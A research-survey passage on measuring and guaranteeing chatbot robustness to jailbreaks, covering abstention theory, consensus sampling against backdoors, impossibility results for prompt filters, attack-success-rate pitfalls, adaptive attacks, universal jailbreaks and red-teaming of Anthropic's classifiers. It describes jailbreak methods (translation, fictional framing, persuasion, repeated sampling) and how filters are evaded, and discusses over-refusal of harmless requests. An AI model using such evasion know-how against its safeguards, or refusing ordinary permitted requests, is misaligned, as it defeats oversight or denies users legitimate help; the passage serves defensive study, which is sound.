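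Like any method that uses a Kullback–Leibler ball around the training data, WARDEN can only reweight prompts already in the training set. If all the harmful requests there are commands, no reweighting adds a polite one. Zhang and colleagues accept that the method offers no guarantee against attacks substantially different from those in training, and they did not test it on prompts from a diffusion model. Since WARDEN changes only how training combines the losses, a developer could apply it to Hu and colleagues' generated prompts, and the two methods might complement each other.

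### A Wasserstein bound for in-context learning

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, take the distributional approach furthest in theory, with a guarantee over a whole Wasserstein ball. Their model reads N solved examples of a linear regression problem with d unknown weights and then predicts a new answer. The nominal distribution describes which problems the model meets, and an opponent may replace it with any distribution within a 2-Wasserstein distance r. With high probability, the worst risk is at most

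(nominal risk) + C₁ · r · √(d/m) + C₂ · r²/√N + O(1/N),

where m is the size of the model's attention heads, the components that relate parts of the prompt to one another. The term with √(d/m) covers shifts in the typical problem, and the term with r² covers greater variety among problems.

They conclude that the largest safe radius grows in proportion to √m, hence the title. The bound supports this as long as the √(d/m) term dominates. The r² term does not depend on m, so it eventually limits how much a larger model can increase the safe radius. They give C₂ as ½, so with 100 examples and a tolerated increase in risk of 0.1, the bound cannot certify a radius above 1.41, however large the model is.

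This setting is very different from a chatbot that refuses requests. The network has a single layer of linear attention, the problems follow normal distributions, and the loss measures errors in a numerical prediction. Nothing in the setting corresponds to a forbidden answer. Zhang, Zhang and Liu say that the main thing that fails for real language models is their key lemma, which equates the network with a standard regression method.

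They also ran a looser test on 21 real models. They flipped the labels on some of the examples in a prompt and recorded how many flips each model could tolerate. In one family, tolerance rose from 44% of labels for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 59% for the 3-billion one, though 59% is outside the 0 to 50% range they describe testing. With fewer examples, the 3-billion model slightly outperformed a 7-billion one. Flipping some of the labels is closer to Huber's contamination than to a Wasserstein shift, and it leaves the model correct examples to pool, which a jailbreak prompt does not.

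Evidence from actual jailbreaks does not support the title either. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tests seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters against five families of attack and finds that size does not predict robustness.

### Known attacks, small models and automated judges

How robust a trained model appears depends heavily on which attacks it is tested against. *MixAT* introduced a method of training on both continuous perturbations and attack text, because continuous perturbations miss some of the weaknesses that text attacks exploit. When Hu and colleagues tested a Llama3-8B model trained this way, four of the attacks succeeded on 1 to 4% of requests, but a fifth, which used generated prompts, succeeded on 77%.

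The same doubt applies to Hu and colleagues' own model. The generated prompts in its test came from the same method as those in its training, although the harmful requests were different. The fall from 88% to 32% therefore shows that the training carries over to new requests, but it is weaker evidence about natural prompts from other sources. Translations and past-tense rewordings motivated the work, but neither is among the five attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns that adversarial training can overfit the attacks it trains on, and reports that some vulnerability recurs across defences when attackers adapt to them.

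All the chatbots in these training experiments were open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The sets of test requests were also small. If an attack fails on all 40 requests in a set, its true success rate could still be about 7%, and if it fails on all 100 in a larger set, the rate could still be about 3%.

Automated judges decided which answers were harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found that the ranking of models changed with how success was measured. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the judge that scored the final answers also helped choose the training prompts. If it misses some type of harmful answer, prompts that produce that type are less likely to enter the training set, and the final test counts those answers as harmless.

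## Guarantees for arbitrary inputs when the system may abstain

An opponent can look for failures outside the training prompts, however widely the developer chooses them. One line of theory therefore places no limit on the inputs, either by contamination fraction or by distance, but allows the system to *abstain*, or decline to answer, instead of risking an error.

### Repeating a single error

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) starts with the attack that produced the worst case under contamination, in which an opponent finds one input that the classifier gets wrong and sends it repeatedly. Here the opponent may control all of the traffic, so a classifier that must always answer can have an error rate of 100%, however well it does on ordinary inputs.

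A *selective classifier* consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs. It answers on inputs in S and abstains on all others. The idea goes back to work on character recognition in 1957. Abstaining doesn't help if the designer fixes S before the opponent moves, because the opponent can then repeatedly submit an input in S that h misclassifies.

Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they found one example that a classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, slightly changing one pixel in each. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain, had an error rate of 77% on a test set containing these copies. Its error rate was only 0.8% on a test set that included capital letters, which were absent from its training data. It rejected most of the capitals as unfamiliar, but each copied letter looked normal by itself,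 and only the number of near-identical letters was suspicious.

### Rejecting where rival classifiers disagree

Their remedy is to look at a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to abstain. Suppose a program gives every email a score between 0 and 100, and an email is spam if its score falls within some unknown interval. The training emails include no spam, so the trained filter calls everything legitimate. Any spam interval must fit into a gap between two neighbouring training scores. The filter can't abstain in every gap, because almost every new email falls into one. But if 50 emails in a new batch fall into the same narrow gap, it can abstain there and keep answering in gaps that contain only one or two. All the spam lies in a single gap, so the filter makes at most two errors on the batch.

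The general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on n labelled inputs from P.
2. Collect n test inputs without labels.
3. Search the permitted class of classifiers for a rival that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share ρ of the test inputs, not counting those already rejected.
4. Reject all inputs on which h and the rival disagree, then search again until there are no such rivals.

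Each round rejects more than a share ρ of the batch, so the search ends within 1/ρ rounds. At that point, h's remaining errors cover at most a share ρ of the batch. Otherwise the correct rule, which is in the permitted class, would qualify as a rival and the search would continue.

The algorithm also rejects few ordinary inputs. Every rival agrees with h on all n training inputs, so the rejected region contains no training input. If n draws from P all miss a region, that region probably has little probability under P. This argument holds only if the permitted class is simple, since a rich enough class could produce a large rejected region that avoids every training input. The usual measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, d is 2.

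Let err_Q be the probability that an input from Q gets a wrong answer, and rej_P the probability that the classifier rejects an input from P. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for any P and Q, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err_Q ≤ 2ρ and rej_P ≤ ρ, where ρ = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With d = 10 and δ = 0.01, ρ is about 10% for 100,000 inputs of each kind and about 1.2% for ten million of each. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks like √(d/n), much more slowly than the d/n rate of ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some classes no algorithm can do better than order √(d/n).

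A version of the theorem covers an opponent who knows the correct rule, the training data, h and the algorithm, and then replaces as many test inputs as they like. This resembles strong contamination without the cap on the share of corrupted data.

The guarantee limits rejections on P because no useful limit on Q is possible. If Q has nothing in common with P, rejecting everything may be the right response. In general,

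rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q).

This is because we can draw an input from P and change it with probability TV(P, Q) so that the result follows Q. The classifier can reject the result only if it would have rejected the original or the input changed. If Q is in Huber's contamination neighbourhood with ε = 0.001, crafted inputs can therefore raise the overall rejection rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The contamination fraction now limits how much more often the system abstains, while the bound on errors holds for any ε.

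### A price for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the slow √(d/n) rate by charging a fixed cost c for each abstention and 1 for each error. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data. It then chooses a probability of abstaining on each test input so as to minimise the worst average cost under any of those rules. The calculation involves nothing unknown, since the algorithm has the training data and the test inputs in front of it. The expected cost per input is at most

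c · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

If c is 0.1, the total variation distance is 0.1, d is 10 and n is 100,000, this is about 0.014. Without any shift it is 0.0036.

This is possible because Goldwasser and colleagues' criterion counts rejections on P even if the batch contains hardly any ordinary inputs. Kalai and Kanade penalize abstentions only on the test inputs the system receives. If an opponent alters some of those inputs, their bound is roughly the penalty the system would incur if it knew which inputs were altered and abstained on exactly those.

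Both methods have to find the classifier in a class that makes the fewest errors on a given dataset, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed that accepting or rejecting the whole batch is no easier than deciding on each input separately. If P can be anything, an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole batches can be turned into an efficient one for rejecting single inputs. An efficient algorithm of either kind for halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, would also solve a learning problem that has been open for decades. Efficient methods do exist when P has a convenient shape, such as a normal distribution.

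### Crafted inputs in a stream

A chatbot can't wait for a batch of prompts before it answers the first one. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, therefore proposed the *adversarial injection model*, in which inputs arrive one at a time for T rounds. In each round, the opponent either lets nature draw an input from P or injects any input whatever. The learner doesn't know which has happened. It predicts one of two labels or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Its total error is

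(wrong predictions in any round) + (abstentions on inputs drawn from P).

An opponent chooses the injected inputs but not their labels, which always follow a fixed rule from a class of VC dimension d. The system is not penalized for abstaining on an injected input, since otherwise the opponent could increase the total penalty by injecting more inputs.

An injected input tests the current prediction and then becomes part of the data the learner uses for later predictions, so in this model corruption comes both before and after the decision.

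Learning a threshold shows how abstention helps. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, P is uniform, and the correct label is "yes" up to some unknown threshold and "no" above it. At any time, the learner has only narrowed the threshold to some gap. If it has to answer, an opponent can keep sending the midpoint of the gap, and the learner can do no better than guess.

Suppose instead that the learner may abstain. While the gap is wider than a millionth, the learner guesses the label that would leave the larger part of the gap open. Each wrong guess at least halves the gap, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, however many inputs the opponent injects. Once the gap is no wider than a millionth, the learner abstains on any input inside it. On average, at most one in a million ordinary inputs will fall there.

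For classes of higher VC dimension, Goel and colleagues replaced the width of the gap with the probability that the remaining rules can label a random set of ordinary inputs in every possible way. Their learner tracks this probability for one size of set at a time, which gives a total error of order d² log T. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combined all the sizes into a single score. Their learner makes at most

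d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

mistakes, and on average abstains on at most two ordinary inputs. For d = 1 and a million rounds, that is at most 48 mistakes, even against an opponent who adapts to everything the learner does.

### The cost of not knowing P

The learner in the example has to know P, because it measures the gap by how much ordinary traffic falls in it. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that without this knowledge the total error can be of order √T, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

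The proof divides the rounds into blocks, for example a million rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws its inputs from about 1,000 new items, exactly one of which has the label "yes". One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary traffic, and the opponent injects the inputs in all the others. The blocks look alike, so an abstention has a one-in-1,000 chance of falling on an ordinary input. Answering "no" to an unfamiliar item has about the same chance of being wrong. The learner faces this choice in a fixed share of the million rounds, and each choice adds about a thousandth of an error on average, so the total is of order 1,000.

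The table compares the orders of the total error for a million rounds, leaving out constant factors.

| VC dimension d | P known, Goel and colleagues (d² ln T) | P known, Blanchard and colleagues (d ln T) | P unknown (√(dT)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 140 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 138,000 | 1,400 | 10,000 |

The gap remains when we include the constants, which matter at this scale. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives an explicit lower bound for one class of VC dimension 1. For a million rounds, it implies that some opponent can force at least 125 errors on average if P is unknown. If P is known, the average is at most 50.

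Yu and Blanchard also gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension when P is unknown, with a total error of order T^(3/4) for a fixed d. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT) and showed that no method can improve on that order. A learner can make fewer mistakes by accepting more wrong abstentions. For any a from 0 up to 1, it can keep its mistakes to order Tᵃ with wrong abstentions of order dT^(1−a). With d = 1 and a million rounds, limiting mistakes to about 32 means abstaining on about 32,000 ordinary inputs.

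These results for unknown P assume that the opponent plans all the injections in advance, but someone writing jailbreak prompts reads each answer before trying again. Blanchard and colleagues give a guarantee against opponents who adapt in this way for some classes, including linear classifiers. For a linear classifier with p features, however, their bound on mistakes over T rounds contains a term of order p⁵(ln T)⁵. With ten features and a million rounds, this term is about 50 billion, far more than the number of rounds.

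### Refusal as abstention

This theory describes a chatbot's incentives better than the neighbourhoods did. Suppose a filter passes harmless prompts to the chatbot and refuses harmful ones. When it can't classify a prompt with confidence, it abstains, which also produces a refusal. Refusing an attacker carries no penalty, but refusing an ordinary customer is over-refusal, which is an error under the model. Yu and Blanchard mention content moderation as a practical use, where an abstention could trigger a cautious default.

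The injection model also limits how many times an attacker succeeds, rather than the share of traffic those successes make up. If an attacker sends the same working prompt a thousand times, a learner that finds out about the first mistake need not repeat it. But a limit of 48 mistakes is not enough for a restaurant whose chatbot must never reveal its soup recipe.

This way of counting refusals is less fair to people who send unusual inputs. Refusing an input that does not come from P does not count against the system, even if it is a reasonable question. If P contains few prompts in some dialect, the system can refuse most prompts in that dialect and still have a low rejection rate on P. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a classifier may abstain at different rates for different groups, and that designers may use abstention instead of collecting representative data.

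The mathematical assumptions are harder to satisfy. All these guarantees require one correct rule that stays the same between training and use, but developers revise their policies and people disagree about what is harmful. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if even the best rule in the class gets a share η of inputs wrong, no algorithm can guarantee that both the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P are below √(η/8). If reviewers' labels conflict with the best rule on 1% of prompts, that limit is about 3.5%.

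The rule must also belong to a simple class. Nobody knows the VC dimension of a class that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it may be enormous. If it were a billion, Rejectron would need more than 200 billion labelled prompts before its bound on rejections fell below 100%. A simpler class would reduce the bound, but it would probably not contain the correct rule, and then the argument that the correct rule would be among the rivals no longer works.

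Missing feedback may be the most serious problem for the injection model. Goel and colleagues let the learner see the correct label after every round. Blanchard and colleagues showed that the learner can do nearly as well if the labels stay hidden after abstentions, but it still has to find out about every wrong prediction. An attacker who gets an answer through a jailbreak has no reason to report it. The operator could have people or another model check the conversations, but the attacker can repeat any success they miss.

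The need for batches is a smaller obstacle. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running their method after the fact, for example once a day on the images a platform has already accepted. This suits a platform that can take images down again, but it is too late for a chatbot that has already revealed a secret. Their guarantee also limits only the share of errors in a batch, so a batch can meet it and still contain a successful jailbreak prompt.

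### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, found a guarantee that needs no correct label, no simple class and no feedback. Their method uses k language models, of which at least s should be safe, though nobody has to know which ones. It picks a model at random, lets it write an answer, and calculates how likely each of the k models was to write the same answer. It then accepts the answer with probability

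(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If only one model would plausibly have written the answer, this ratio is small. The method makes up to N attempts and abstains if it accepts none of them.

The combined system's chance of giving an unsafe answer is at most N times the average chance for the s safest models, for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe". Suppose s = 3 and the three safest of five models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe answer to some prompt. With N = 10, the combined system's chance is at most one in 100,000, even if an opponent built the other two models. The bound holds for each prompt separately, so it does not depend on how the attacker chose the prompt or how often other people send it.

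The method works only if the safe models tend to give similar answers. The system abstains on about 3% of prompts if each attempt has a 30% chance of acceptance, but on about 90% if the chance is 1%. Two harmless chatbots rarely phrase a long answer the same way, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation.

They also expect the method to help more against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a particular model, than against jailbreaks. Some jailbreak prompts work on many models, and the bound is useless if the s safest models are all likely to give a forbidden answer. In Hu and colleagues' terms, consensus sampling should protect much better against model-specific prompts than against data-specific ones, which tend to work on many models.

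### Limits on prompt filters

The filter has been a simple classifier so far, but it could also be a small language model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such filter can protect every model. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of crafted prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no filter running much faster than the model can tell the crafted prompts from the harmless ones.

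The theorem assumes that some cryptographic puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working at once. The filter's designer may use real data and query the model while building the filter, but once in use, the filter cannot fully inspect the model's parameters.

Letting the filter abstain does not solve this problem, because a filter that cannot distinguish two kinds of prompt must refuse both at nearly the same rate. If it refuses 1% of the harmless prompts, it refuses only about 1% of the crafted ones.

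This is compatible with Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes that the correct rule belongs to a class the algorithm can search. In Ball and colleagues' setting, no fast rule separates the two kinds of prompt, so no class of fast filters contains the correct rule.

The result concerns a model that Ball and colleagues designed for the proof. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, for example, attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts, which are programs that handle payments automatically. The result is a good reason to distrust a promise that one filter will protect every model. It is weaker evidence about filters on existing chatbots, because it does not show that those chatbots behave like the constructed model.

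A filter that reads the model's answers has more information to work with. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering answers is easy if harmful ones are easy to recognise. The restaurant, for example, could compare each answer with the soup recipe. When harm is hard to judge, they prove a second impossibility result, which holds even for filters that use more computing time than the model. Their example of such a case is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

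The theorem about prompts no longer applies if a developer gives the filter as much computing time as the model, but this adds considerable computation to every message. Ball and colleagues doubt that such a filter would make sense, because the developer would first have to make it trustworthy, and a trustworthy system that powerful could replace the model.

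## What tests of deployed models measure

Developers and outside testers try to measure how well the filters on existing chatbots work, because they cannot determine this from theory. Some report the share of real conversations that a filter refuses. Others report how many harmful requests on a chosen list get an answer, or how many hours or dollars an attacker needs to find a prompt that works. People call all of these measures of robustness, but they measure different things.

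### Averages over a chosen list

The most common figure is the attack success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as an average over n harmful requests, with up to K attempts at each:

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{t≤K} J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ),

where qᵢ is a request, yᵢₜ is the model's answer on attempt t, and J is a judge that gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

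Like adversarial risk, this measure takes a worst case for each input and then averages, but its maximum runs only over the prompts that the testers tried, rather than every permitted input. With one attempt per request, there is no maximum to take, and the attack success rate is the model's average loss under a distribution that the testers built by choosing the requests, the attack and the judge. In Huber's terms, the rate measures loss under one particular H, whereas the contamination guarantee covers the worst H.

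Maloyan makes a similar point about systems with a fixed set of possible outputs. As the number of tests grows, the attack success rate approaches the system's true vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks, so a longer list makes the estimate more precise but doesn't extend it to other attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. If those requests were a random sample, the margin of error would be at most about one percentage point, compared with 14 points for a sample of 50, but the result would still apply only to those four families.

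The measured success rate also depends on what testers count. The company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute held a competition to attack AI models, and calculated each model's rate by dividing the number of successful breaks by the number of chats. The lowest rate was 1.47%, for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But contestants broke every model on every forbidden behaviour, so counting behaviours instead of chats would give every model a rate of 100%. The 1.47% would predict the success rate of real attackers only if they were as skilled as the contestants and made a similar mix of attempts.

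### What the judge counts as success

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three automated judges. The simplest judge counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model that checks whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the three models.

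| Type of attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0 | 0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to two of the judges and the least successful according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help the attacker.

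The language model counted more than a third of the fictional scenarios as successes, while the classifier counted none, so the language model was not always the strictest judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for individual answers, so they could not say how often each judge was wrong.

A judge's mistakes matter more when the attacker gets many attempts. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests in their original wording to Llama 2, one of the three models, and collected 100 answers to each. With one answer per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% under the refusal-phrase judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words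 from the request.

If a judge mistakes one harmless answer in 100 for a harmful one, independently each time, its errors add at most one percentage point to the attack success rate when there is one answer per request. With 100 answers per request, the judge would report success on about 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The 42% is therefore the more interesting figure, because it suggests that a model can refuse an undisguised request once and still answer it within 100 attempts.

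The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. On Vicuna, another of the models, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests and the fictional scenario on 32%, according to the language model. But rewriting could use up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional scenario could use only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five answers, the success rate of rewriting fell to 16% and that of the fictional scenario rose to 66%. The change also left rewriting with fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

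All these percentages come from small models and a short list of requests, and nobody repeated the full experiment to see how much the results vary. The model used as the third judge also helped construct some of the attacks. These weaknesses make the exact figures uncertain, but they could hardly explain the gap between 96.0% and 2.7%.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Even with a perfect judge, a fixed list contains only attacks that people wrote before seeing the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

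Both results can be correct, because only Nasr and colleagues chose their attacks after seeing the defence. A low attack success rate on a fixed list shows that a defence stops the attacks on that list. A developer can use such a list to check that an update has not reopened an old weakness, but a low rate is little evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

A high attack success rate in tests with adaptive attackers is strong evidence that a model is vulnerable, because anyone can check the successful prompts. A low rate is weaker evidence of robustness, since the testers may simply not have tried hard enough. Tests of monitors also depend on the choice of attacks. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a case study in which the way testers selected attacks could undermine claims that a monitor was reliable.

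Nasr and colleagues let their attackers use considerable resources, and a defender could object that few real attackers would do the same. A defence that raises the time needed for a successful attack from ten minutes to a week would stop most casual attackers, but it would look useless if researchers reported only an attack success rate above 90% after a week's work, without measuring the effort needed to succeed.

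### Effort to the first universal jailbreak

Nearly every chatbot fails on some prompt, so the worst loss over all prompts is useless for comparing chatbots. Testers can instead measure how long it takes to find a prompting strategy that does serious damage.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, defines a *universal jailbreak* as a strategy that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of requests in a domain. The paper focuses on such strategies because someone without expertise who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need many detailed answers and could not check whether they were correct.

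This differs from a high attack success rate in the order of averaging and maximising. Let a(s, q) be 1 if strategy s works on request q, and 0 otherwise. Testers who count a request as broken when any strategy works on it report

(1/n) Σ_q max_s a(s, q).

A universal jailbreak requires a single strategy that works on most of the requests, so the relevant quantity is

max_s (1/n) Σ_q a(s, q).

No single strategy can work on a larger share of requests than the attack success rate, which counts a request as a success if any strategy works on it. Suppose testers try ten strategies on ten requests, and each strategy works on only one request, a different one for each strategy. The attack success rate is 100%, but no single strategy works on more than 10% of the requests. A model can therefore fail on every request in a list and still have no known universal jailbreak.

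The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the effort required varied greatly. For requests about biological misuse, its experts broke one leading model in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. For another model, released six months later, they needed over seven hours and a new attack.

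The effort needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a researcher at the institute, reports about five hours of work for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A single figure for a model can therefore hide how little protection it has on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the differences to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

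The news site The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request tested. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work are hard to compare once software does the searching, because a model that once took days of expert work to jailbreak may then take mainly computing time.

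### The price of a search

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in dollars: it estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. The toolkit combines known techniques automatically, and a combination counts as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

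Breaking Grok 4.5 in every domain tested cost $58, and breaking it in cybersecurity alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert attackers could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

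Other testers had more success against GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. This need not contradict FAR.AI's result. OpenAI blocked the reported attacks before release, so the two groups may have tested different safeguards. The effort needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the search method, and the institute's specialists may have found attacks that FAR.AI's toolkit cannot construct.

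The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak also depends on how the tester defines "universal". A strategy that works on seven of eight questions meets FAR.AI's threshold of three-quarters but falls short in Anthropic's more recent tests, which require all eight. Comparing this effort across testers therefore requires the same care as comparing attack success rates across judges.

### Anthropic's filters and their costs

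Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on artificial conversations. Developers write rules about permitted and forbidden content, and language models use these rules to generate both harmless and harmful conversations. In the 2025 design, one filter checks the user's prompt, and another checks the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some participants did extract harmful information.

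One reported attack at first seemed to succeed. The filter had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed this error.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version, which raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests it refused over 95% of attack attempts, compared with 14% without filters. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so combining those results with the second version's refusal and computing figures would make one system look more thoroughly tested and more practical than the evidence supports.

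Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report human attacks, refusals and computation for each of four designs. They count a strategy as a serious break if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. They measure computation relative to the older design, which is set to 100.

| Design | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
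|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Reading the prompt and the answer together helps because an attacker can make each look harmless on its own. The production version saves money by first examining the chatbot's internal calculations, which adds almost no cost because the chatbot performs them anyway. It sends only about 5.5% of conversations to a separate filter.

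The production version saves a lot of computation, and this is easy to verify. The evidence that it is harder to break is weaker because it is based on a single break. If this version were no better than the oldest design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing at most one. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers learn from their failures. The protected chatbot, the rewards and some of the questions also differed between tests.

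Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version. They found one serious break, which took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions at the required level of detail. That is encouraging, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret. Participants in the reward programme found none for the third design either, yet experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

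Users of a public service can also spend far more time looking for weaknesses than testers can. If 10,000 users each spend an hour attacking the service, they spend almost six times the testers' total. This comparison overstates the danger, because most users would be less skilled than the testers and would repeat one another's ideas. But if a search took 30 hours to find a weakness, a developer cannot conclude from that alone that the public will take long to find it.

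Some jailbreaks are less useful to an attacker than others because disguising a conversation can make the chatbot's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that could get past the older filters. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The difference between the attacks suggests that someone might find another that reduces accuracy less.

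The refusal rate of 0.050%, or 500 per million requests, comes from real traffic. Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran the production filter without letting it block anything and counted the requests it would have refused. This rate roughly corresponds to the rejection rate on ordinary inputs in the theory of abstention, except that some of the flagged requests may have come from attackers.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's refusal rate of 0.050% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a reduction of nearly 90%. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. Two other designs in the table refused less than the production version. A low refusal rate is easy to achieve by itself, since a filter that never blocks anything has a rate of zero.

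### Deciding when a filter is good enough

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The aim, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the potential for misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. The company also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. Amodei may extend that delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

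The refusal rate on real traffic predicts how many customers a filter will inconvenience, as long as the traffic stays similar. To choose between two filters, a developer can compare their attack success rates on the same list of prompts, with the same judge and number of attempts. Neither measurement shows whether a determined attacker would find a universal jailbreak.

A search cost comes closer, because we can compare it with what the attacker stands to gain. Few people would spend $58 to get a €10 voucher from a shop's chatbot, but a competitor might pay $14,000 for a valuable secret recipe. However, if a working strategy becomes public, later attackers can use it without paying for the search, so a high search cost protects a service only if its operator also notices and repairs breaks quickly.

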